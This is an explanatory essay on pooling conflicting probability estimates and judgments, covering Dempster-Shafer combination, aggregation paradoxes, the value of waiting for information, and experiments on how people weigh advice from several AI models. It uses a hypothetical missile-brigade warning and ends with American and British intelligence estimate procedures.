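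According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, simple linear pooling often outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a proof that each scoring rule in a broad class has its own pooling formula that guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a randomly chosen expert. That formula is linear pooling for the Brier score and logarithmic pooling for the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more severely.

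Track records are a sounder basis for unequal weights than rank or reputation. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists past performance in the same broad domain first among the factors associated with accuracy. The project's top forecasters continued to perform well, although some of the experts it consulted had predicted that their luck would run out. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they could not separate the forecasters' skill from the effect of being told they were exceptional.

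Suppose B has the best record, and the staff gives it half the weight and A and C a quarter each. Both kinds of average fall to 49%. For an action with a threshold of 50%, this change in weights alone would reverse the decision. The staff could also correct each agency's estimates before pooling them, a step that another team in the tournament found useful. If launches had followed only 60% of A's 80% estimates, the staff would enter 60% for A, and the equally weighted average would fall to 48%.

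Linear pooling doesn't allow giving A more weight on vehicles and B more on orders. Dietrich and List explain that unless an agency's weight is the same for every event, the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. In the two-target example, taking the chance of a strike on the airfield from A and the chance of no launch from B gives 70% + 70% = 140%.

The tournament has limited relevance to the brigade because its forecasters were people and most questions concerned events months away, not a launch that an enemy might be trying to hide. AI models reading the same records tend to make the same errors, so a staff should extremize their average less than it would for a diverse group of people. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes the project's leaders as saying that its forecasts beat those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.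 The margins remain classified, so outsiders can't judge how much of the advantage came from better forecasters and how much from better pooling.

### Dempster-Shafer combination

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these cases. Engineers often use it to combine sensor data. Each source distributes a total mass of 1 over the possibilities and can leave some of it uncommitted, meaning that this part of the evidence favours neither side.

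Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* uses a partially reliable witness as one of its main models. If a witness who is reliable with probability 0.6 reports a launch, 0.6 of the belief mass goes to a launch. The other 0.4 remains uncommitted, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

To apply this to the brigade, suppose A commits 0.6 to a launch, B commits 0.4 to no launch, C commits 0.1 to a launch, and each leaves the rest uncommitted. Splitting the uncommitted mass evenly gives back the familiar 80%, 30% and 55%. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of two sources and assigns each product to whatever the two have in common:

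| | B: no launch (0.4) | B: uncommitted (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: launch (0.6)** | contradiction, 0.24 | launch, 0.36 |
| **A: uncommitted (0.4)** | no launch, 0.16 | uncommitted, 0.24 |

The rule then discards the contradictory mass, $K$, and scales up the rest to total 1:

$$m(X)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{Y\cap Z=X}m_1(Y)\,m_2(Z)$$

Here $K$ is 0.24, so the staff divides everything else by 0.76 and repeats the procedure with C. The final masses are 0.52 for a launch, 0.19 for no launch and 0.29 uncommitted. The theory's lower bound on the probability of a launch, called belief, is 52%. The upper bound, called plausibility, includes the uncommitted mass and is 81%. A commander whose threshold is 70% couldn't tell from these bounds whether the probability meets it. If no agency had left anything uncommitted, the rule would have given 68%, the same as Bayesian combination with a prior of 50%.

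Discarding the contradiction can be misleading. Zadeh (1984), in *Reviews of Books*, imagines a defence minister who asks experts where a foreign submarine is hiding in the country's waters, and some answer that there is no submarine. If, for example, four of ten experts place it in one bay, one places it elsewhere and five deny that it exists, Dempster's scaling drops the five denials. Support for the bay then rises from 40% to 80%, even though half the experts think there is no submarine.

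### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh's best-known objection concerns two doctors examining one patient. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, use a version with these masses:

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second doctor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

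The doctors' opinions overlap only on the tumour, which receives a mass of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The other 0.99 is contradiction. Discarding it and dividing the remaining 0.01 by 0.01 makes the tumour certain, although both doctors considered it unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million. If the three possibilities were a launch, an exercise and a mutiny instead of illnesses, a fusion program could report to the commander that a mutiny was certain.

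Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor rules out concussion by assigning it zero, and the second rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only illness left. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, following a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni, instead models the doctors as having considered different lists of illnesses, so the patient may have what either of them diagnosed. Dempster's rule then gives 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion", using masses of 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1.

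Another remedy is discounting, which leaves some mass uncommitted in case a source is unreliable. If the staff allows a 10% chance that each doctor's report is worthless, the rule gives 41% each to meningitis and concussion and 13% to the tumour, and leaves 5% uncommitted.

*DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem, since in Zadeh's original the illnesses exclude one another and both doctors choose from the same list. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't fix the rule when conflict remains high. There is also no principled level of conflict at which to reject the result. If the limit were 0.70, a staff would accept a result with a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one with 0.7001.

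Dezert and colleagues built the example as an electronic circuit, with a lamp for each illness and electric currents representing the doctors' masses. When they connected the two halves, the currents matched the simple average. This is weak evidence against the rule, because currents add when they join, and nothing in the circuit represents one doctor ruling out what the other believes.

The rule's defenders are right that the problem comes from treating a probability of zero as literally impossible, since Bayesian combination with equal priors would also make the tumour certain. But this doesn't make the rule safe to use in a command post. A classifier that rounds a small probability down to zero could cause the same failure, and the output would show only a confident answer.

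Several rival rules keep the contradiction visible. For the two doctors, *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* shows that Yager's rule assigns 0.99 to "don't know", while Dubois and Prade's rule assigns 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion". *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Philippe Smets proposed skipping the scaling and accepting that the truth might not be on the list of possibilities. For the brigade, that would leave 0.26 of the mass marked as contradiction, a useful sign that somebody should check the sources before relying on the result.

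### Rankings without a majority winner

Planning tools often rank courses of action instead of estimating probabilities. Suppose three of them rank a strike, a blockade and waiting:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | Strike | Blockade | Wait |
| Tool 2 | Blockade | Wait | Strike |
| Tool 3 | Wait | Strike | Blockade |

Tools 1 and 3 rank a strike above a blockade, tools 1 and 2 rank a blockade above waiting, and tools 2 and 3 rank waiting above a strike. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one, even though each tool's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

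A staff that votes on two options at a time will still get an answer, but the answer depends on the order of the votes. If the staff compares a strike with a blockade first, the strike wins and then loses to waiting. If it compares a blockade with waiting first, the blockade wins and then loses to a strike. The option introduced last wins, so the officer who sets the agenda can choose the outcome. Awarding points by rank doesn't help either, because all three options tie.

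Cycles may be uncommon. With three tools and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one, about 6% if all are equally likely. Cycles can't occur if every tool places the options on the same scale, such as increasing force, and ranks an option lower the further it is from the tool's first choice. Tool 3 breaks this pattern by ranking the middle option last. That ranking might be justified, for example if a blockade would give the enemy time to hide the launchers.

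### Majorities that contradict themselves

Combining yes-or-no judgments raises a related problem. Suppose all the agencies agree that a launch is imminent only if the brigade has fuelled its missiles and headquarters has sent launch orders. Agency A sees fuel trucks and infers that orders have gone out. Agency B also thinks the missiles are fuelled but has intercepted no orders. Agency C has a report of orders, but its informant insists that the trucks carry water.

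| | Fuelled? | Orders sent? | Launch imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency B | Yes | No | No |
| Agency C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for a launch and rejects the conclusion. A report compiled by majority vote would therefore contradict itself, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to a paradox about courts that Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986, versions of which appeared as early as 1922. In the court paradox, three judges may find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, yet vote that the defendant is not liable.

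Christian List and Philip Pettit turned the paradox into a general theorem in 2002. They proved that when the questions are connected as they are here, no rule can meet all of the following conditions. The rule accepts any consistent judgments, treats all the agencies alike, and always gives a complete and consistent set of answers. It also settles each question only from the votes on that question, in the same way for every question.

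Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar result for rankings half a century earlier. As *Applying Fourier Analysis to Judgment Aggregation* (2018) states it, no rule can respect every unanimous preference, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid having a dictator all at once. Ignoring irrelevant alternatives means that the group's choice between a strike and a blockade depends only on how each tool ranks those two. The theorem assumes at least three options and a rule that turns any set of rankings into one consistent ranking. Franz Dietrich and List later linked the two subjects. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), they showed that in a broad class of problems, including Arrow's, any rule that settles each question separately makes one participant a dictator.

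*Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (2015) calls this question-by-question requirement the key condition. It sounds fair but ignores the connections between questions, which the majority in the example violated.

### How institutions avoid the contradiction

The theorems show that no method can meet all the requirements at once, but an institution can get an answer by giving one of them up. A staff can have the agencies vote only on fuelling and orders, then deduce whether a launch is imminent. In the example, this gives the answer yes. If the agencies instead vote only on the launch, the answer is no. Deducing the answer has the advantage that the reasons support the conclusion.

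The two procedures also make different mistakes. Suppose each agency has a 70% chance of being right about fuelling and, independently, a 70% chance of being right about orders:

| True situation | Result measured | Vote on fuelling and orders | Vote on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuelled, orders sent | Launch recognised | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | False alarm | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | False alarm | 5% | 2% |

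Voting on the conditions recognises more launches but also raises more false alarms, so it would suit a decision to disperse aircraft better than a decision to strike first. Under these assumptions, the contradiction appears 13% of the time when a launch is imminent. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) describes similar assumptions in List's analysis of how often the dilemma occurs.

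Conflicting assessments can also be combined as probabilities. Linear pooling averages the probabilities for each event separately, and it needs no dictator because an average can fall between yes and no. Dietrich and List report that, under certain conditions, the dictatorship result returns if agencies may use only a fixed set of values, such as multiples of 10%, so even rounding may cause this problem.

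Analysts who average probabilities must also choose whether to combine the reasons or the conclusions. Suppose a launch requires both fuelling and orders, which two agencies treat as independent. One agency gives each condition a 90% probability, and the other gives each 10%. Their estimates for a launch are then 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the conditions first gives 50% for each, and multiplying those gives 25%. In a separate paper, Dietrich and List develop a pooling method that starts from the premises, which here are the two conditions. A staff has to choose its procedure before it sees the numbers, or its members will argue for whichever one gives the answer they want.

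An institution can also limit the questions it puts to a vote. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) explains that the sets of questions safe for majority voting are those in which every contradiction comes down to two statements that can't both be true. The brigade example fails this test because its contradiction takes three statements: the missiles are fuelled, orders have gone out, and no launch is imminent.

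A commander can have the planning tools predict the consequences of each course of action instead of ranking the options. The tools might estimate the losses from a strike, a blockade and waiting, and the commander would average the estimates and decide how much each kind of loss matters. Applying one person's consistent values to the averages produces a single consistent ranking. The tools' predictions can still change that ranking, so the commander is not a dictator in Arrow's sense. Tool 1 would be a dictator if the headquarters always adopted its ranking, and the other two tools would then contribute nothing.

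A staff can also require more than a two-thirds majority before it states anything as the joint view. This prevents the contradiction about the brigade, but with three agencies it means all of them must agree. They don't agree on fuelling, orders or a launch, so the joint assessment would leave all three questions open.

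## How disagreement leads to delay or to a hasty choice

A staff with three conflicting estimates can calculate roughly how long to wait for better information before dispersing the aircraft. But people seldom decide this way. In experiments, they sometimes put off choices for no good reason and sometimes accept bad advice too readily.

### When waiting is worth it

Let $c$ be the cost of dispersing the aircraft when no launch comes, and $m$ the cost of leaving them in place when one does. If the probability of a launch is $p$, dispersing has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$ and staying has an expected cost of $pm$. Dispersing is better when $pm>(1-p)c$, which rearranges to

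$$p>\frac{c}{c+m}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose a needless dispersal does 4 units of harm, counting fuel, disruption and what the enemy learns from watching, and losing aircraft on the ground does 6. The threshold is 4/10, or 40%. Agency A's 80% and Agency C's 55% then favour dispersal, and Agency B's 30% favours staying. If losing the aircraft would do 20 units of harm instead, the threshold drops to 4/24, about 17%. All three estimates are above that, so the commander can order the dispersal without resolving the disagreement.

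With losses of 4 and 6 units and a pooled estimate of 55%, dispersing has an expected loss of 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 units and staying has an expected loss of 0.55 × 6 = 3.3, so the commander should disperse. Even perfect information about the enemy's plans would save only 1.8 units, so waiting for it is not worthwhile if the delay would lose more than that.

Imperfect information is worth less than perfect information. Suppose the next satellite picture would show fuelling in 80% of cases when a launch is coming and in 20% when it isn't. Seeing fuelling would raise the probability of a launch to 83%. Seeing none would lower it to 23%, and the commander would keep the aircraft in place. Acting on the picture would have an expected loss of 1.02 units, 0.36 from false alarms and 0.66 from missed launches, so having the picture reduces the expected loss by 0.78 units. If a blurrier picture were right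 only 60% of the time, the probability of a launch would still be 45% even if it showed no fuelling. The commander would disperse the aircraft whatever it showed, so it would have no value for this decision.

Waiting also carries the risk that the brigade fires first. If a launch is equally likely at any hour of the day and the aircraft can leave at once, each hour of delay adds 0.55 × 6 / 24, or about 0.14 units, to the expected loss. Perfect information would justify waiting up to 13 hours, and the sharper picture about seven. Each hour spent waiting for the sharper picture adds slightly less, 0.11 units, because it would miss a fifth of launches anyway. If losing the aircraft means a loss of 20 units instead of 6, perfect information is still worth only 1.8, because it can only prevent a needless dispersal, but each hour of delay adds 0.46. The longest justified wait then falls to just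 under four hours.

These sums do not include the distance between the agencies' estimates. Information is worth most when the pooled estimate is close to the 40% threshold, up to 2.4 units at exactly 40%, compared with 0.8 at 80%. A wide gap can still justify a short pause if it suggests that one agency lacks information another has. Asking B whether it has seen A's photograph takes minutes and might move the estimate across the threshold.

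### Putting off a choice between options

The best-known experiments on delay gave people options that each had some advantage. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, argued that people are more likely to defer a choice when it involves more conflict. In one of the tests, described in *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993), people imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. They could buy one or wait to learn more about the models.

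| Players on offer | Bought one | Waited |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap, popular Sony | 66% | 34% |
| The Sony and a better, dearer Aiwa, both on sale | 54% | 46% |
| The Sony and an inferior Aiwa at full price | 76% | 24% |

Adding a second good player made people more likely to leave without either. This is odd if people pick whatever they value most, since anyone who preferred the Sony to waiting could still have bought it. Shafir and colleagues suggest that people look for reasons they could defend, so a second good option weakens the case for the first, while a bad one strengthens it. A planning tool that adds an obviously poor third course of action might therefore hurry a staff into choosing without giving them any new information.

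Another of their examples is closer to the commander's wait for a useless picture. Students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, but the offer would expire the day before the results came out. For $5 they could keep it open until they knew. The holiday was bought at once by 54% of those told they had passed and 57% of those told they had failed. Among students who didn't know the result, only 32% bought it and 61% paid to wait. Many were paying for news that would probably not have changed their decision and would only have given them a clear reason for it, either reward or consolation.

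*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants, including comparisons like the one with the CD players, and concludes that they cast doubt on the earlier evidence that conflict leads to delay. These replications tested trade-offs between options, so they don't bear on the Hawaii result. Conflict may still delay some decisions, but a theory of military paralysis should not rely on the CD player result.

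The importance of a decision may be a better predictor of delay. In the seven experiments in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015), people put off important decisions more than trivial ones, even when delay brought no benefit and cost them money. The effect did not depend on conflict between the options, and it disappeared only when one option was clearly best. If commanders share this habit, they would tend to wait longest when deciding on a first strike. That may often be wise, because the threshold for a first strike is high and it can't be undone.

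Deadlines can counter this tendency to delay. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, a set of five studies, found that time pressure made people less likely to defer a high-conflict choice when the options differed in their good features, but not when they differed in their bad ones. A commander's position is closer to the second case, since waiting could leave aircraft to be destroyed on the ground, while dispersing them needlessly could alarm an enemy.

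### Why conflicting experts seem worse than vague ones

A commander whose experts disagree is unsure of the facts, unlike shoppers who know the facts about two good CD players but can't decide what they want. Suppose two sources each say that the chance of a launch is between 30% and 80%. If instead one says 30% and the other says 80%, the overall uncertainty is much the same, but people react differently. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two equally believable sources that conflicted. They also considered conflicting sources less credible. However, preferences were split almost evenly when the possible outcome was bad, as it is in most military warnings.

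People seem to dislike conflict between sources largely because it makes the sources less credible. Across four experiments, *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty* found that changing how credible the sources seemed also changed how much people disliked conflict. Preventing the loss of credibility weakened or removed the dislike. A commander may therefore trust both A and B less because they contradict each other, even when each has reported accurately on different evidence. A note explaining that one agency watches vehicles and the other listens to radios might help preserve that trust.

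Professionals also react to conflicting estimates. Laure Cabantous and colleagues found that American insurers tended to charge more to cover floods and hurricanes when experts gave conflicting probabilities than when they agreed on a vague range. For house fires, the insurers charged less when the experts conflicted.

It is less clear how much this matters in a real decision. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, used lotteries in which people could take a certain $5 or gamble on a prize of up to $120. The chance of winning was given either by two conflicting sources, one giving 25% and the other 75%, or as a range from 25% to 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treated conflict and vagueness alike in such choices between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one. They showed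 an overwhelming aversion to conflict only when choosing directly between a conflicting lottery and a vague one. Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, acknowledges that it is still debatable whether conflict and vagueness are distinct kinds of uncertainty.

A commander usually has to decide whether to move the aircraft, not whether to rely on conflicting experts or vague ones. That decision resembles the first kind of lottery, where the aversion disappeared. Disliking conflict also doesn't necessarily cause delay. People tend to make more pessimistic estimates when sources conflict, perhaps because they feel they must pick one source and the worst estimate seems the prudent choice. A commander who did that would adopt A's 80% and disperse the aircraft immediately.

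### Several AI advisers

Experiments with more than one AI adviser are more relevant to the problem of conflicting analyses. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked crowd workers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with a recommendation from an AI model. Some also saw a second opinion on every review. These workers followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy didn't change significantly, but decisions took longer. It made no difference whether the second opinion was presented as coming from a person or from another AI.

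In a third experiment with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let participants request a second opinion instead of showing one every time. The option did not lengthen decisions. Participants who requested one followed wrong advice less often without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't, so this finding is weaker evidence than the rest.

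In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants each judged 50 cases of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want a second date. They answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. Answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not on reoffending. Accuracy was no higher with five advisers than with three.

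The split among five advisers had a large effect on how often people gave up their first answer for the majority's:

| Split among advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Final answers were more accurate than first answers in all three tasks after a 4–1 split, but not after a 3–2 split, when confidence also fell significantly in two tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion. A simpler possibility is that people were right to give a 3–2 majority little weight. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a 3–2 majority is right no more often than one adviser alone.

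Their results also show that a single dissenter helps people keep a correct answer. Participants who had started with the right answer on income kept it only 21% of the time when three advisers unanimously gave a wrong one, but 60% of the time when one of the three dissented. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks. These results reproduce in a laboratory the danger of a wrong analysis that nothing contradicts, and they show that a single contrary output reduced it a good deal.

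However, people don't always use a contradiction shown on screen. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. All participants saw a language model's overall verdict, and half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications. The two conditions resemble an intelligence platform that merges its sources and one that shows them side by side. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

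When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference, and people rejected wrong advice about 46% of the time either way. Agreement reassured people even though both verdicts came from the same model and their agreement carried no information. Nobody had told the participants that disagreement might be a warning, and by design it wasn't one, so ignoring it did them no harm. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that showing people a conflict is enough to make them act on it.

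Lu's participants did react to disagreement, perhaps because their second opinion came from outside the system. Participants in the car experiment may have thought the overall verdict had already settled the matter.

None of these experiments can detect paralysis, because every participant had to give an answer and no opportunity expired while they thought. Slower decisions and lower confidence are consistent with early paralysis, but also with ordinary care.

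### Following the machine, or ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It includes acting on their bad advice and failing to act because they raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and either mistake can lead to deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected this. The Navy's own investigation described a narrower error, in which crew members reported that the airliner was descending although the system's data showed it climbing.

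When several systems disagree, a person can accept the output that fits an existing view and dismiss the others. Time pressure may encourage this. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction before answering, and those with less time moved away from wrong predictions less. In the other, they answered before seeing the prediction, and those with less time were less willing to change their answer. Time pressure seems to make people stick with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own answer. President Trump's attachment to the first account he heard of the Minab missile looks similar, although he had no deadline and may have had other reasons to prefer it.

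The wording of a question can also affect which evidence people give weight to. Shafir and colleagues describe a problem in which people read about two divorced parents, one average in every respect and the other with striking strengths and weaknesses. When asked who should get custody of the child, 64% chose the second parent, but 55% also chose that parent when asked who should be denied custody. A bold course of action also has striking strengths and weaknesses, so a staff that asks its AI tools which plan to adopt may choose the same plan it would have rejected first if it had asked which to drop.

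### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct test of these errors on people with military training. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same exercise in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults. They chose people aged 25 or younger who had been to university, so that the group would resemble the cadets.

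Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. They gave an answer and then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

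On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right. A regression limited to wrong advice predicted rates of 18.2% and 8.3%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made little difference to either group.

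Algorithm aversion was about the same in both groups, at 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, but their figures probably overstate the difference. They say the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their count of 1,592 trials is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. There were 702 people with five easy rounds each, and 45% of them were advised by an AI, which gives about 1,580 rounds. If the analysis included all of these rounds, many of the supposed rejections came from people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

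The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice against 52% for the other group, and people who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI did not predict who made the error, so AI courses may not have protected the cadets. The difference could also reflect timing, because the surveys were three years apart and chatbots became familiar to almost everyone in between.

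On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed. The cadets' skepticism might make them slower to adopt a wrong answer, but the experiment didn't measure how long they took and gave each cadet only one adviser at a time.

### From volunteers to headquarters staffs

Experts under time pressure do not appear to freeze when they use AI. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots simulated emergencies in which they had to pick an airport to divert to. Pilots decided faster when the system pointed out problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and then recommended a few airports once the emergency began. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 trauma clinicians limited time to make decisions about 12 simulated patients. The clinicians made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations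 than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. But in both experiments only one system gave advice, so neither tested what happens when two systems contradict each other.

Experiments on volunteers may overstate how blindly staffs would trust a machine and understate how much they would delay. Training probably reduces blind trust, as it may have done at West Point. Greater stakes seem to encourage delay, and a missile warning has far greater stakes than a used car. Staff officers also work in groups, so experiments on people answering alone at a screen can't test Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about veto players.

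This research offers stronger evidence for premature commitment than for paralysis. Several experiments directly recorded people accepting wrong advice, most readily when the advisers agreed. The evidence for paralysis consists of longer decision times, lower confidence and research on deferral whose central result has replicated poorly. The comparison is uneven, though, because a task that requires an answer can lead to a wrong commitment but not to a missed deadline. A fairer laboratory test would give trained officers two or more contradictory systems, a real penalty for every minute of delay and a launch time they don't know. It would then compare how long they waited with how long the information was worth waiting for.

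## How intelligence agencies reconcile conflicting assessments

In the missile-brigade example, the commander receives three estimates as the agencies wrote them. National leaders more often receive a text that agencies have already argued over. American agencies negotiate a joint judgment and print dissents beside it. British agencies negotiate until everyone accepts one text, while several Israeli services can each send the government their own assessment. The procedure affects how much disagreement leaders see and how long they wait for an answer.

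### The American estimate

The National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal American intelligence product, a judgment on a major question issued in the name of all 18 intelligence agencies. Senior officials or members of Congress usually request it. A specialist at the National Intelligence Council writes terms of reference, which set out the questions, the drafters and the timetable, and circulates them to the agencies. Analysts from several agencies write a first draft, which the council criticises. Agency representatives then go through the text line by line, give each key judgment a confidence level, and ask those who collected the intelligence whether the sources are as good as the draft implies. The agency heads then approve the estimate as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. The process normally takes several months and can take more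 than a year.

An agency that can't accept a judgment in an estimate can have its own view printed there. Officials still call this "taking a footnote", though longer dissents now appear in the main text or in a box. Analysts might write in an estimate about the brigade that a launch was likely, but that Agency B disagreed because it had intercepted no orders. The commander could then ask whether the crews were keeping radio silence, a question that a pooled figure of 55% would not prompt.

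Line-by-line negotiation also encourages vague wording. If one agency puts the chance of a launch at 30% and another puts it at 80%, both can agree to write that a launch "cannot be ruled out", but the reader learns almost nothing from that phrase.

Agencies can also be wrong when they all agree. In September 1962, an estimate with no dissents judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that it would, but he was away on his honeymoon. Brenner (2026) points out in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that a political disagreement had stopped American spy flights over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, analysts relied on past Soviet behavior, which included no such deployment.

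### What the analytic standards require

The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence ratings without explaining them, and its main conclusions were wrong. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on the quality of analysis, which the Belfer Center (2024) identifies as the origin of Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued the directive in 2007. The later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns each range of probability a term, with one set of synonyms:

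| Term | Probability | In the brigade example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Agency B's 30%; a dispersal threshold of 40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Agency C's 55%, at the upper edge |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Agency A's 80%, at the lower edge; a first-strike threshold of 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

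The terms prevent one agency from using "likely" to mean 30% while another uses it to mean 80%, but they can hide the information a commander needs most. "Unlikely" covers both 25% and 44%, which support different orders if the threshold for dispersing the aircraft is 40%. The directive requires the terms but doesn't forbid adding a percentage. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main products in 1976.

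The directive requires analysts to state their confidence level and the probability in separate sentences. Readers could easily take "We have high confidence that a launch is likely" to mean that a launch is nearly certain. Agency C would write in one sentence that there is a roughly even chance of a launch, and in another that it has low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one informant.

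Other rules make disagreements easier to trace. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their minds. They must also tell readers about significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies. An analyst who thinks colleagues are distorting a judgment for political reasons can complain within the agency and then, confidentially, to an ombuds at ODNI.

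An assessment can follow all of these rules for reasoning and writing and still be wrong. The rules are set by a directive, which ODNI can rewrite. A Senate Intelligence Committee bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would put them into law. It would also require longer assessments to include a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, alternatives and differences between agencies. The President's Daily Brief would not need this section but would still have to mention significant differences. This would keep the brief short but give the president less help in judging a dispute.

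### One agreed view in Britain

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Its staff draft an assessment, test it with experts across government and take it to the committee, which agrees on a single text. Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on Iraq explained that the committee does not issue minority reports. If the evidence is inconclusive, it can describe more than one interpretation, but only if all members consider each a reasonable possibility. A prime minister might read that a brigade could be preparing for either a launch or an exercise, without learning that one agency firmly believed it was a launch and another firmly believed it was an exercise.

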